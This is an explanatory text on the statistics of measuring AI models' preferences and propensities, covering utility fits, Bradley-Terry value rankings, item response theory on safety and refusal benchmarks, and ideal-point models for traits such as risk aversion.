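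In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, accuracy was highest for lives saved, grouped by religion (98.6% on average), and lowest for policies (92.1%). Many of the religion pairs probably contrast a small number of lives with a large one, which makes the answer obvious. The result for policies is more impressive because those pairs have no such numbers to compare. Studies could show this difference in difficulty by reporting accuracy separately for pairs with small and large utility gaps.

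Robustness tests can have the same weakness. Mazeika and colleagues found high correlations between GPT-4o's utilities when they changed the language, the wording of the question or the labels of the options, so the broad ranking is unlikely to depend on one prompt. But when a list contains outcomes as different as asteroid impacts and coffee mugs, the extremes produce a high correlation even if many outcomes that are close together in the ranking change places.

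### What the numbers mean

Because the average utility is set to 0 by convention, a negative utility doesn't mean that a model dislikes an outcome. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 1, 0 and −1. If the researcher adds a disaster seven points below the worst of them and centres the scale again, their utilities become 3, 2 and 1. All three are now positive, although the model's preferences among them haven't changed. Finding the point at which an outcome is neither good nor bad takes further questions, which a later section covers.

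The size of a gap between two utilities is also hard to interpret, because it measures how consistently the model chooses one outcome over the other, which need not match how much more the model values it. If gaps do behave like amounts of value, a gamble with a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing should have a utility halfway between those of $100 and $0. Mazeika and colleagues found that such predictions were more accurate for models with higher MMLU scores (the correlation between error and score was −0.87). This supports treating the gaps as more than a by-product of noise, at least in the more capable models.

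Exchange rates put a heavier burden on the scale. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving $N$ lives in country $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another, and concluded that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If two countries' curves have the same slope $a$ and differ in utility by $g$, the exchange rate is $e^{g/a}$. With a made-up slope of 0.2, a difference of 0.46 gives a rate of about 10 and a difference of 0.32 gives a rate of about 5, so a small error in utility can double the rate.

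When Khan and colleagues let GPT-4o answer "no preference", they averaged ratings instead of recalculating these rates, so their experiment provides no alternative to the ten-to-one figure. For now, the order of the countries under forced choice is better established than any particular rate.

### Comparing separate fits

Utilities from separate fits are not directly comparable, because the gap between two options' utilities also depends on how randomly the AI model chooses. For example, when a model answers with one token, its probability of choosing A over B is $\sigma((l_A - l_B)/T)$, where $l_A$ and $l_B$ are the logits and $T$ is the temperature. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 therefore halves every gap in a Bradley-Terry fit, although the logits do not change.

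To compare models, a researcher needs an anchor, meaning outcomes whose value is assumed to be the same for every model. Two anchors fix both the zero and the unit:

$$u'_X = \frac{u_X - u_{\text{low}}}{u_{\text{high}} - u_{\text{low}}}$$

If the anchors are receiving $10 and receiving $500,000, a score of 0.5 means the outcome's utility is halfway between theirs. Comparing two models' scores assumes that both models care equally about the difference between those sums, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

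Mazeika and colleagues also note that their prompts describe outcomes without specifying the rest of the world, so each model can assume a different background. A model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign a low utility to news of a cure. They report that this causes little distortion in practice but accept that utilities from different models are "not perfectly comparable".

This affects their finding that more capable models have more similar utilities, which they attribute to overlapping training data. Noise is a more serious problem here than differences in unit, because their similarity measure ignores the overall size of the utilities. Two sets of imprecise estimates resemble each other less than two precise sets, even if the underlying preferences are equally similar. Weak models would therefore look less alike than strong ones even without real convergence. To separate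 the two explanations, researchers could fit each model's utilities twice, on separate halves of its data, and check how closely the two fits agree.

### Ranking values from dilemmas

The same models can rank values, such as honesty or privacy, if each option in a dilemma stands for a value and choosing that option counts as a win for the value. In interim results posted on the forum LessWrong, Tim fitted a Bradley-Terry model to a dataset by Zhang and colleagues with 43,960 questions and 3,302 values. Each question sets two values against each other, and a grader scores how strongly the response expresses each one, from 0 to 6.

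In one question, a volunteer on a police investigation asks how to recover deleted files. The two values being compared are "legal justice" and "experience sharing", and the question is worded to favour legal justice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance and scored 2 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing. If the higher score decides the comparison, legal justice wins, even though the response did little for either value.

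Because many questions lean towards one value, Tim added a term for the wording. In its simplest form, the model is

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j + bz)$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of a value, $b$ is the effect of slanted wording, and $z$ is 1 if the wording favours $i$, −1 if it favours $j$ and 0 if it is neutral. This works like the correction for position bias.

| AI model | Held-out contests predicted correctly |
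|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o3 | 62.6% |
| o4-mini | 62.4% |

The 63.9% for GPT-4o is far below the 92.0% that Mazeika and colleagues found for its choices between outcomes. Sparse data may explain part of the difference, since each value appears in only about 27 questions on average. But Grok-4's ranking predicts well on the same questions, so this cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4o may weigh a value differently from one situation to the next, or its responses may express both values about equally, so that noise in the grading determines the result. In either case, a model that ranks outcomes coherently may not rank abstract values coherently.

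Tim's results also show why comparing separate fits is risky. "Dramatic craft" lies 7.10 points above "narrative restraint" for Grok-4 and 1.73 points above it for GPT-4.1-mini. Both models favour dramatic craft, but Grok-4 doesn't necessarily care about it four times as much. Its gap may be larger because its contests are more predictable overall.

Dilemmas lose more information when an option represents several values. In the study by Mahajan and colleagues, the chosen action counted as a win for every value it represented. Suppose that truthfulness has a strength of 2 for some model, while privacy and loyalty have a strength of 0. If privacy always appears alongside truthfulness and against loyalty, the model will choose that side 88% of the time. Privacy then gets the same win rate as truthfulness, although it had no influence on the choices.

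A better approach is to add up the strengths of the values on each side and fit the difference:

$$P(\text{action 1}) = \sigma\left(\sum_{v \in 1} \theta_v - \sum_{v \in 2} \theta_v\right)$$

This model can attribute the choices to truthfulness only if the two values sometimes appear apart. If they always appear together, the choices determine only the sum of their strengths, not how it divides between them. The formula also assumes that the values' strengths add up and that a value is involved to the same degree in every dilemma where it appears. For example, it gives truthfulness the same weight in a dilemma about a white lie as in one about a forged medical record. Researchers can reduce these problems by writing dilemmas that vary in which values appear together and how much is at stake.

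## Comparing models with item discrimination models

Utilities fitted to one AI model's choices have their own scale, so researchers can't use them to tell which of two models favours human oversight more. To compare models, researchers give many of them the same items and fit all the responses together, usually with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for human tests. IRT assigns each AI model a trait level and each item one or more numbers that describe how the chance of passing changes with the trait.

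### The two-parameter model

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL. In this model, the probability that AI model $m$ passes item $j$ is

$$P(x_{mj} = 1) = \sigma(a_j(\theta_m - b_j))$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the AI model's level of the latent trait, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty and $a_j$ is its discrimination. In a study of preferences, a model "passes" an item by giving the response that the researcher counts as a sign of the trait, so a difficult item need not require skill. If the trait is deference to human oversight, asking permission before wiping a whole archive might have a difficulty of −2, because nearly every model asks. Asking before removing one temporary file might have a difficulty of 2, because only very deferential models do.

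The curve is steepest where the trait level equals the difficulty, and its slope there is $a/4$. Near that point, a rise of 0.1 in the trait adds about 5 percentage points to the pass rate when $a = 2$, but just over 1 when $a = 0.5$.

If every item has the same discrimination, the 2PL reduces to the Rasch model, $\sigma(\theta - b)$. The Stanford AIMS Lab points out that this is the Bradley-Terry model with an item in place of the second competitor.

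Researchers often fit the 2PL by marginal maximum likelihood:

1. Assume that trait levels across AI models follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. For a trial set of difficulties and discriminations, calculate how probable each model's full row of responses is at every trait level, and average over the distribution.
3. Adjust the difficulties and discriminations until the observed rows are as probable as possible.
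4. Hold those values fixed and find each model's most probable trait level given its responses.

As in Thurstone's model, the unit is arbitrary, and setting the standard deviation to 1 fixes it. Reversing the sign of every trait level, difficulty and discrimination changes no prediction, so the researcher must also choose which end of the trait counts as high. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) settle this in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* by not allowing negative discriminations.

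### Item information and the plain average

An item's Fisher information measures how precisely a response to it locates a model on the trait. Under the 2PL, it is the $p(1-p)$ of the Bradley-Terry model multiplied by the square of the discrimination:

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2 \, P_j(\theta)\,(1 - P_j(\theta))$$

Take two items that both have difficulty 0 but differ in discrimination:

| | Sharp item ($a = 2$) | Weak item ($a = 0.5$) |
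|---|---|---|
| Pass rate at $\theta = -1$ | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Pass rate at $\theta = +1$ | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Information at $\theta = 0$ | 1.00 | 0.0625 |
| Information at $\theta = 2$ | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Information at $\theta = 3$ | 0.01 | 0.04 |

At a trait level of 0, models pass each item half the time, so $P(1-P)$ is 0.25 for both items and their information differs only because of $a^2$. The sharp item therefore provides $2^2 / 0.5^2 = 16$ times as much information. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of a trait estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. To get a standard error of 0.5 near the middle of the scale, a researcher needs about 4 sharp items or 64 weak ones.

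The sharp item has this advantage only near its own difficulty. A model with a trait level of 3 almost always passes the sharp item, so the weak item is nearly four times as informative at that level. A good test therefore needs sharp items at many difficulties.

A plain average gives both items the same weight. If one AI model passes only the sharp item and another passes only the weak one, both score 50%. But the first model's pattern is 4.5 times as probable at a trait level of +1 as at −1, and the reverse is true of the second model's, so the average discards evidence about the trait. Under the 2PL, as the Stanford chapter notes, weighting each pass by the item's discrimination and adding up the weights keeps all of this evidence. The two models then score 2 and 0.5.

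A plain average can lose a lot of information when most items are weak. For example, on a test with 10 sharp items and 90 weak ones, all with difficulty 0, the weighted score carries 15.6 units of information about a model near the middle of the scale, while the plain average carries 10.6. The ten sharp items alone would carry 10, so the 90 weak items add only 0.6 units when a plain average is used.

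Weighting makes sense only if discriminations really differ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that they varied roughly tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks. On all eight, the 2PL did better than a version that gives all items the same discrimination, both by a likelihood-ratio test and by AIC, which subtracts a fixed penalty for each extra parameter. By BIC, whose penalty rises with the number of AI models, the simpler version did better on seven. They attribute this to the size of the penalty, not to equal discriminations. They are probably right, but the BIC result still suggests that about 170 models provide little data for estimating hundreds of separate discriminations.

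Some measurement theorists prefer the Rasch model on principle because the gap in log-odds between two AI models is the same on every item, which gives the trait a consistent unit. Under the 2PL, the gap is $a_j(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$, which differs from item to item. The Stanford chapter also gives the opposing view, that a 2PL scale is good enough for ranking models and that discarding items until the rest discriminate equally wastes information. The second view seems more practical for comparing propensities, as long as nobody relies much on the exact size of a gap.

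Researchers can also use information to choose items adaptively, much as Mazeika and colleagues chose pairs, by giving each model the most informative item at its current estimated trait level. On three benchmarks, ten items that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose this way predicted the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random items. By 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Choosing items by information is therefore most useful when each item is expensive to run, as with long agent tasks. The target was the full benchmark score, a plain average, so the result doesn't show that a weighted estimate measures the trait better.

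Refusals also distort averages, as in the earlier example of Model B. Kang (2026) argues in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* that rankings by average score are misleading when responses are missing and items also differ greatly in difficulty. The 2PL can put models with missing responses on a common scale because it accounts for which items each model answered, but it assumes that refusals don't depend on the answers the models would have given.

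### Near-zero and negative discrimination

If an item's discrimination is near zero, models pass it about equally often at every trait level. The item may be irrelevant to the trait, like a question about favourite colours in a test of deference to oversight. Its wording may be so confusing that models answer at random. Or models may fail it when they have either too much or too little of the trait, which a curve that only rises or only falls cannot describe.

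"Irrelevant" here means unrelated to whatever the other items have in common. Suppose 18 of the 20 items in a test of deference instead measure how well a model follows formatting instructions. The two items that do measure deference will have low discriminations, and a researcher who deletes low-discrimination items will remove the only useful ones. A high discrimination shows that an item correlates with the rest of the test, so researchers still have to read the items to find out what the test measures.

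If an item's discrimination is clearly negative, models with more of the trait pass it less often. The simplest cause is reversed scoring, for example when a script gives 1 to agents that delete files without asking. Swapping 0 and 1 fixes this.

A second trait can produce the same sign, in which case reversing the scores changes what the test measures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single trait to the items of all eight benchmarks and summarised how strongly responses to each benchmark depended on it. The figure was +0.92 for HarmBench, which rewards refusals, and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises them. When they averaged these two benchmarks with SORRY-Bench, another test of refusing harmful requests, using the original scores, 25 adaptively chosen items reproduced the full ranking of models with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation rose to 0.96 after they reversed the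 OR-Bench-Hard scores.

The reversed version is easier to measure because all three parts now reward refusal. But it no longer measures good behaviour, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. A researcher who wants to reward both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones should report a score for each.

Negative correlations can also reveal broken items. The Stanford chapter describes how Truong and colleagues searched nine benchmarks for questions with warning signs, such as results that correlated negatively with other questions or with the total score. In the best case, human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. Some had wrong answer keys, and in others the grading program treated "$7.00" and "7" as different answers. Preference items have no correct answers for experts to check, as mathematics questions do, so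 the researcher has to read the responses and decide whether the scoring rule matches the trait.

Many fitting procedures cannot produce a negative discrimination. Qu and colleagues' constraint rules it out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' main analysis does too, because it assumes that discriminations follow a log-normal distribution, which contains only positive numbers. The −0.64 came from a separate analysis that allowed both signs. Under a positive-only rule, a reversed item tends to get a small positive discrimination and looks merely uninformative. Researchers can catch this by correlating each item with the total score on the other items before they fit the 2PL.

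### Discrimination depends on the respondents

An item's discrimination depends on which models answer it. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 2 in a mixed pool of old and new AI models whose trait levels have a standard deviation of 1. A second researcher tests only the new models, whose trait levels have a standard deviation of 0.25 on the same scale. When she rescales these trait levels to a standard deviation of 1, the item's discrimination falls to 0.5, although no model has changed its answers.

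The pool of models can also change what an item measures. Weak agents may delete files without asking mainly because they can't find the approval tool, while strong agents may do so mainly because they lack deference. An item that tests for this behaviour could discriminate well in both a weak pool and a strong pool, but measure skill in the first and deference in the second.

In *Measure what Matters*, for example, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave situational judgment tests to 250 personas, which are written descriptions of invented police officers that a language model then played. Each persona had a life history and a type, such as "tough cop" or lazy "avoider". Each test item describes a realistic situation from police work and asks which of six plausible actions the respondent would take. Every action expresses one trait from the HEXACO model of personality, such as conscientiousness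 or agreeableness.

Because the respondent chooses among six actions, Yost and colleagues extended the 2PL. The probability that persona $p$ chooses action $k$ in scenario $j$ is

$$P(Y_{pj} = k) = \frac{e^{\alpha_{jk} + a_j \theta_{pk}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{6} e^{\alpha_{ji} + a_j \theta_{pi}}}$$

where $\theta_{pk}$ is the persona's level of the trait that action $k$ expresses and $\alpha_{jk}$ is the action's general appeal in that scenario. Each scenario has a single discrimination $a_j$, which sets how strongly differences in all six traits affect the choice.

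Of the 150 scenarios, 114 (76%) had a discrimination above 1, and only four were below 0.5. Yost and colleagues' starting assumption put about 32% of scenarios above 1, so the high share reflects the responses. But the assumption also allowed only positive values, so no scenario could have shown a negative discrimination, whatever the personas chose.

The result is good evidence that the scenarios separate these personas, but much weaker evidence that they would separate one company's AI model from another's. Yost and colleagues wrote the personas to be different, and a lazy officer and a tough cop should act differently in an emergency. Twenty AI models without personas might all choose the same action, which would leave no differences from which to estimate the scenario's discrimination.

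Even among the personas, responses varied more with the scenario than with the persona. In a separate analysis, scenarios explained 38.9% of the variance and personas explained 3.75%. Yost and colleagues treat the 3.75% as a lower bound because it covers only average differences between personas, and a persona that acts unusually in a few scenarios may barely change its average.

Personas are an attractive way to get a large pool of respondents, because a researcher can write hundreds of them but cannot find hundreds of unrelated AI models. They suit studies of how much a role changes one model's behaviour. But to compare different models, a researcher has to re-estimate the discriminations from those models' responses.

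### Small pools and priors

Human tests often have thousands of respondents and a few dozen items. AI benchmarks have thousands of items and perhaps a hundred models, which makes item discriminations hard to estimate.

The worst case is an item that happens to divide the models perfectly. Suppose four models have trait levels of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and only the upper two pass. With difficulty 0, the fit keeps improving as the discrimination rises, so the best estimate is infinite:

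| Discrimination $a$ | Likelihood | Likelihood × prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 1.00 | Below 0.000001 |

The last column shows the effect of a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the researcher sees the data. This invented prior is log-normal, with half its probability below 1 and very little above 5. The table scales the prior to equal 1 at $a = 1$. With the prior, the best estimate is about 1, because four responses are too few to justify an extreme value. A large pool with the same clean split would give a much higher estimate.

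Without a prior, choosing the items with the highest estimated discriminations makes the problem worse. Among thousands of items, some will divide a small pool of models neatly by luck, and these will rank highest. Their estimated discriminations will be closer to average when other models answer them.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this with a split-half test. They divided the AI models into two groups at random, fitted the 2PL to each and took the 25 items with the highest discriminations in the first group. Then they checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second group. They averaged the results over ten random splits, with and without priors on the discriminations and on the items' baseline pass rates:

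| Benchmark | Discrimination kept without priors | Discrimination kept with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Priors help, but the best AdvBench items still lose about a third of their apparent discrimination in a new group of models. Part of the improvement may be automatic, because a prior strong enough to force every discrimination to 1 would give 100% in this test while removing all information about which items are better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the estimates unchanged, which is some evidence against this explanation. There is further evidence from their adaptive tests, where the selected items predicted the scores of models left out of the fitting.

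Random splits probably make the estimates look more stable than they are. Of the 192 models in the full study, 36 come from Alibaba's Qwen family, and a random split will usually put closely related models in both halves. If Qwen models share a quirk that makes an item look highly discriminating, it will look that way in both halves. A stricter test would fit the 2PL to some developers' models and evaluate it on the rest.

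### Sample size and non-normal traits

The number of AI models a study needs depends on what it estimates. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) found that 12 models were enough for stable estimates of difficulty, using models from across the whole range of capability and up to 32 runs of each model per item. A few well-chosen models can estimate difficulty because it depends largely on the overall pass rate. Discrimination depends on how the pass rate changes from model to model. Running each model 32 times measures its pass rate precisely but still gives only 12 points on the trait scale, so one unusual model can change the estimated slope.

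Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, used simulations to test when IRT gives reliable answers. They took item parameters and capability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial responses under three IRT models. Because they knew the true values behind the responses, they could measure the errors in the estimates. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, they compared four ways of fitting:

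- Marginal maximum likelihood, the procedure described above.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameter values instead of looking for a single best one.
- Variational inference, a faster method that replaces the exact distribution of plausible values with a simpler one.
- A neural network of the kind that Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, proposed for large benchmarks.

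The classical methods could become too slow or demanding to run on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their trait levels were not normally distributed. A researcher with thousands of items and few models therefore faces both problems, and a fit may be wrong even if it finishes without an error message.

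Qu and colleagues had similar trouble with real data from 2,211 AI models, where the standard program for marginal maximum likelihood failed to converge on four of six large benchmarks. In their simulations, a popular variational program, which *py-irt* (2022) introduced to fit larger data sets, was substantially less accurate than the alternatives. Qu and colleagues were promoting their own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing, but their results agree with those of Jiang and colleagues.

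Non-normal trait distributions are common even outside AI. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (2026) refitted 504 sets of test responses with a flexible distribution in place of the normal one. In more than half of them, the two distributions differed by at least 10 percentage points in the share of respondents below some trait level (for example, 50% under the normal distribution and 60% under the flexible one). Reliability usually changed little if the item estimates stayed fixed, but refitting the items as well produced larger changes in some data sets.

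AI models are especially likely to form clusters, because developers release many versions of the same model and train them to follow similar policies. Suppose half the models in a pool refuse almost every sensitive request and the other half refuse almost none. If every model in one cluster passes an item and every model in the other fails it, the item's difficulty must lie between the two clusters, but the responses can't show where, or whether the item's curve rises gradually or suddenly. The normality assumption and the priors then determine much of both estimates.

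Researchers can check their own study the way Jiang and colleagues checked the method. They simulate responses for the same number of AI models, with trait levels clustered as in the real pool, and see whether the fit recovers the discriminations they put in. If it doesn't, they can still compare the models using equal discriminations or a strong prior, and report whether the ranking changes under the 2PL. If the ranking changes, they can read the items with the highest estimated discriminations, since a few of them may determine the order.

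## Traits where too little and too much both count as failure

An AI model can be either too reckless or too cautious to choose well, whereas more skill at arithmetic never makes it less likely to solve a sum. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These options pay $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is the best. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so only a model between these extremes passes the item.

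A curve that only rises, like that of the ordinary two-parameter model, suits ability but cannot describe an item whose pass rate rises with risk aversion and then falls. Suppose a pool contains ten reckless, ten moderate and ten cautious models, and only the moderate ones pass. If the two extremes are equally far from the middle, the best-fitting slope is zero, so the fitted curve gives every model a one-in-three chance of passing, even though the item perfectly separates moderate models from the rest. If every item on a test is like this, the fitted trait becomes moderation, and reckless and cautious models both score lowest.

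Political scientists have the same problem when legislators on the far left and far right both vote against a moderate bill. Methods that assume rising curves can then make extreme legislators look like centrists, as *pumBayes* (2025) points out.

### Ideal-point models

Psychologists addressed this problem in attitude surveys with ideal-point models, also called unfolding models. These build on Thurstone's 1928 proposal that people agree most with the statements closest to their own position. Someone might reject "taxes should rise slightly" because they want a large rise or because they want a cut. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (Lei and Rodriguez, 2026) describes these as disagreeing "from above" and "from below".

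The best-known version is the generalised graded unfolding model of Roberts and colleagues (2000). *Microstate Response Model* (2026) gives its general formula. For a statement with only two possible answers, it reduces to

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{e^{-a\tau}(e^{ax} + e^{2ax})}{1 + e^{3ax} + e^{-a\tau}(e^{ax} + e^{2ax})}, \qquad x = \theta - b$$

Here $b$ is the statement's location and $\tau$ controls how far from it people still agree. In the denominator, the 1 dominates for people far below the statement and $e^{3ax}$ for people far above it. With $a = 1$ and $\tau = -2$, the probability of agreeing is 0.88 at the statement's location, 0.53 two units away in either direction and 0.12 four units away.

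The choice of curve can greatly affect individual scores. *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* (2018) describes a comparison on personality data where scores from rising-curve and ideal-point models correlated at about 0.98 across all 2,000 people. But among the 100 people with the highest ideal-point scores, the correlation was about −0.40 for some traits. The overall agreement may be so high because people who write personality questionnaires usually drop middling statements, which fit rising curves badly. The review also describes a mathematical result showing that principal components analysis, a standard way of counting dimensions, finds a spurious second dimension in ideal-point data that have only one.

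Ideal-point models do not always fit better than rising-curve models. Stark, Chernyshenko and colleagues, in *Item Responding in Personality Assessment*, found that they fitted personality items at least as well, and attributed this to their flexibility, since they can also produce rising curves. But in *Using item response theory to investigate the structure of anticipated affect*, Zampetakis, Lerakis and colleagues (2015) found that a rising-curve model better fitted 1,624 students' answers about which emotions they would expect to feel when starting a business. According to the 2018 review, people may also treat statements as hurdles to clear when a test has high stakes. An AI model trained to give approved answers might respond to a questionnaire similarly, so researchers should fit both kinds of curve before choosing one.

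### The two-sided model

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adapted the ideal-point idea from agreement with statements to success on tasks. Each item has an ideal band from a lower limit $b_l$ to an upper limit $b_u$, and a model should pass if its propensity $\theta$ lies inside. They build the curve in three steps:

1. Multiply a rising logistic curve by a falling one. The first gives the chance that the model has enough of the trait, and the second the chance that it doesn't have too much:

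$$\sigma(a(\theta - b_l)) \times \sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

2. Make the slope steeper for narrow bands. If $r = (b_u - b_l)/2$ is half the width of the band, the adjusted slope is

$$a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$$

3. Divide by the height of the product at the middle of the band, so that the peak is exactly 1:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{\sigma(a'(\theta - b_l)) \, \sigma(a'(b_u - \theta))}{\sigma(a'r)^2}$$

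For an item with limits −1 and 1 and a base slope of 1, half the width is 1, so the adjusted slope is $1 + e - 1$, or about 2.72.

| Propensity $\theta$ | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| −1 or 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| −2 or 2 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

After the first step alone, even a perfectly placed model passes only 53% of the time, and a narrower band would lower that rate further. Similarly, in the unfolding model, raising $\tau$ from −2 to −0.5 narrows the range of agreement but also lowers the peak from 0.88 to 0.62.

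To explain why this is wrong for tasks, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues ask a model to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red causes failure. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, only a much stronger preference for red does. But a model that prefers blue should pass both items, however wide their bands are.

Like difficulty in the two-parameter model, each limit marks roughly the point where the pass rate is one half. With a base slope of 1, the pass rate at a limit is always between 0.50 and 0.57, and the item in the table is the worst case. If one limit is far enough away, the formula becomes the two-parameter model, and the curve only rises or only falls.

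Because the formula peaks at exactly 1, a model at $\theta = 0$ has zero probability of failing the item in the table. A single careless mistake therefore rules out $\theta = 0$, even if hundreds of other answers support it. Allowing every model a small chance of failing any item would fix this.

### Telling reckless models from cautious ones

Suppose a model fails an item with limits of −1 and 1, on a scale where higher values mean more risk aversion. The probability of failure is 0.93 whether the model's propensity is 2 or −2, so the failure doesn't show whether the model is too cautious or too reckless. Repeating the item wouldn't help, because both propensities give the same expected failure rate.

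A second item with a different band can separate the two. If its limits are 0 and 3, the formula gives these pass rates:

| | Limits −1 and 1 | Limits 0 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious model ($\theta = 2$) | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Reckless model ($\theta = -2$) | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The probability of failing the first item and passing the second is about 0.89 for the cautious model and 0.02 for the reckless one, so this result supports a propensity of 2 about 43 times as strongly as −2. With many items, the researcher chooses the $\theta$ with the highest likelihood. This is more accurate than a shortcut such as choosing the value that lies inside the bands of the largest number of passed items. In a simulation with 1,000 items and a true propensity of −1.5, a shortcut of this kind gave −1.09, while maximum likelihood gave −1.51.

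Pass-or-fail scoring also discards which wrong answer the model chose. In the opening example, a model that takes the $10 is too cautious and one that takes the 1% gamble is too reckless. Researchers who keep the raw answers could therefore model which option was chosen, and often learn from a single item in which direction the model errs.

### Setting the limits with a rubric

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1, set each item's limits by reading the item alongside a written rubric, rather than estimating them from the responses of many AI models. The rubric describes seven levels of the trait, from −3 to +3, with examples. GPT-4.1 first identifies the unbiased option. It then works down from level 0, judging whether an agent at −1, then −2, and so on, would still choose that option more than half the time. The last level that passes becomes the lower limit. It finds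 the upper limit in the same way, working upwards.

In one item, a researcher can choose a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400 or a 75.2% chance of $515. The gamble is worth about $387 on average, so only a strongly risk-seeking agent would choose it. GPT-4.1 set the limits at −1 and +3.

Because the limits come from the text of the items, researchers can measure one model without testing any others, and adding new models never changes an old estimate. They can also label the items of an existing benchmark. In exchange, every estimate depends on the rubric and the annotator:

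- If all the limits are half a level too high, every estimate will also be half a level too high, and the responses will fit just as well as before. Comparisons between models survive this error, but a claim that one model is risk-seeking may not.
- If the bands are too wide, biased models look more extreme than they are, and if the bands are too narrow, they look closer to neutral. The procedure tends to make them too narrow. When an agent at level 1 passes and one at level 2 fails, the true limit lies somewhere in between, but GPT-4.1 writes down 1.
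- Since GPT-4.1 always starts from 0, every band contains 0. The procedure cannot represent a task that requires a definite lean, such as one where only a fairly deferential agent would ask before deleting a file.

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) give some idea of the annotator's errors in a follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. They released 8,376 items and rubrics for 28 propensities. GPT-4o wrote the items to have particular limits, and GPT-5.1 then set limits without seeing the intended ones. Both of GPT-5.1's limits matched the intended ones exactly for 30.5% of the items and were within one level for 83.2%.

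The mismatches were systematic. GPT-5.1 tended to shorten the longest bands and to extend bands past 0 when they were meant to end there. Fewer than 9% of the bands meant to end at 0 matched exactly. For items about universalism, a concern for the welfare of all people, only 54.4% of bands were within one level at both ends. An error of one level is large on a seven-level scale, especially for models close to neutral. Because a language model produced both sets of limits, even perfect agreement would not show that they are correct. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the right range.

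Every intended band in this collection also extends to one end of the scale, as in −2 to +3. An agent can therefore fail each item in only one direction within the scale, and a rising or falling curve would describe the item almost as well as a hump-shaped one. The collection can measure both recklessness and caution by combining items whose bands reach the top of the scale with items whose bands reach the bottom, but it barely tests the hump-shaped curve.

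### Shifting propensities with prompts

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve language models, ten from six open-weight families plus GPT-4o and o1, on 1,412 items covering four propensities: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion or extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions beyond one's knowledge. For each propensity, every model answered under seven system prompts, each instructing a different level of bias from −3 to +3, and once without a system prompt.

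The measured propensity usually followed the instructions. The correlation between the instructed and measured levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. For introversion, though, only four of the twelve models reached 0.9.

Some of the apparent exceptions come from failed fits. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's correlation of 0.60 on introversion as resistance to the prompts. But when they told it to be extremely introverted, the estimate was 1.44 with a standard error of 1.96, which is too imprecise to be of practically any use. The other six estimates rise steadily from −1.94 to 2.30, as expected if GPT-4o was following the prompts.

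A high correlation doesn't show that the units are right either. GPT-4o's correlation on ultracrepidarianism was 0.97, although its measured level ranged only from −1.77 to 1.34 when the instructions ranged from −3 to 3. The prompts also resemble the rubrics. For risk aversion, for example, the +2 instruction is to choose the safer option unless the risky one is worth more than twice as much on average. Agreement therefore shows that the items can detect a bias a model has been told to display.

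### Predicting success on other tasks

The second experiment tested whether propensities help predict which tasks a model will get right. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a classifier for each model, first using 18 ratings of how much ability each task requires, then adding the task's propensity limits. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

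| Tasks | Information added to the ability ratings | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 360 questions, half of them unanswerable | Limits for ultracrepidarianism | +0.016 to +0.019, depending on the prompted bias |
| The same questions | Limits for all four propensities | +0.003 to +0.020 |
| Six ordinary benchmarks, tested on one left out of training | Limits for three propensities | +0.019 (p = 0.007) |
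| The same benchmarks, all included in training | Limits for three propensities | +0.0015 (p = 0.38) |

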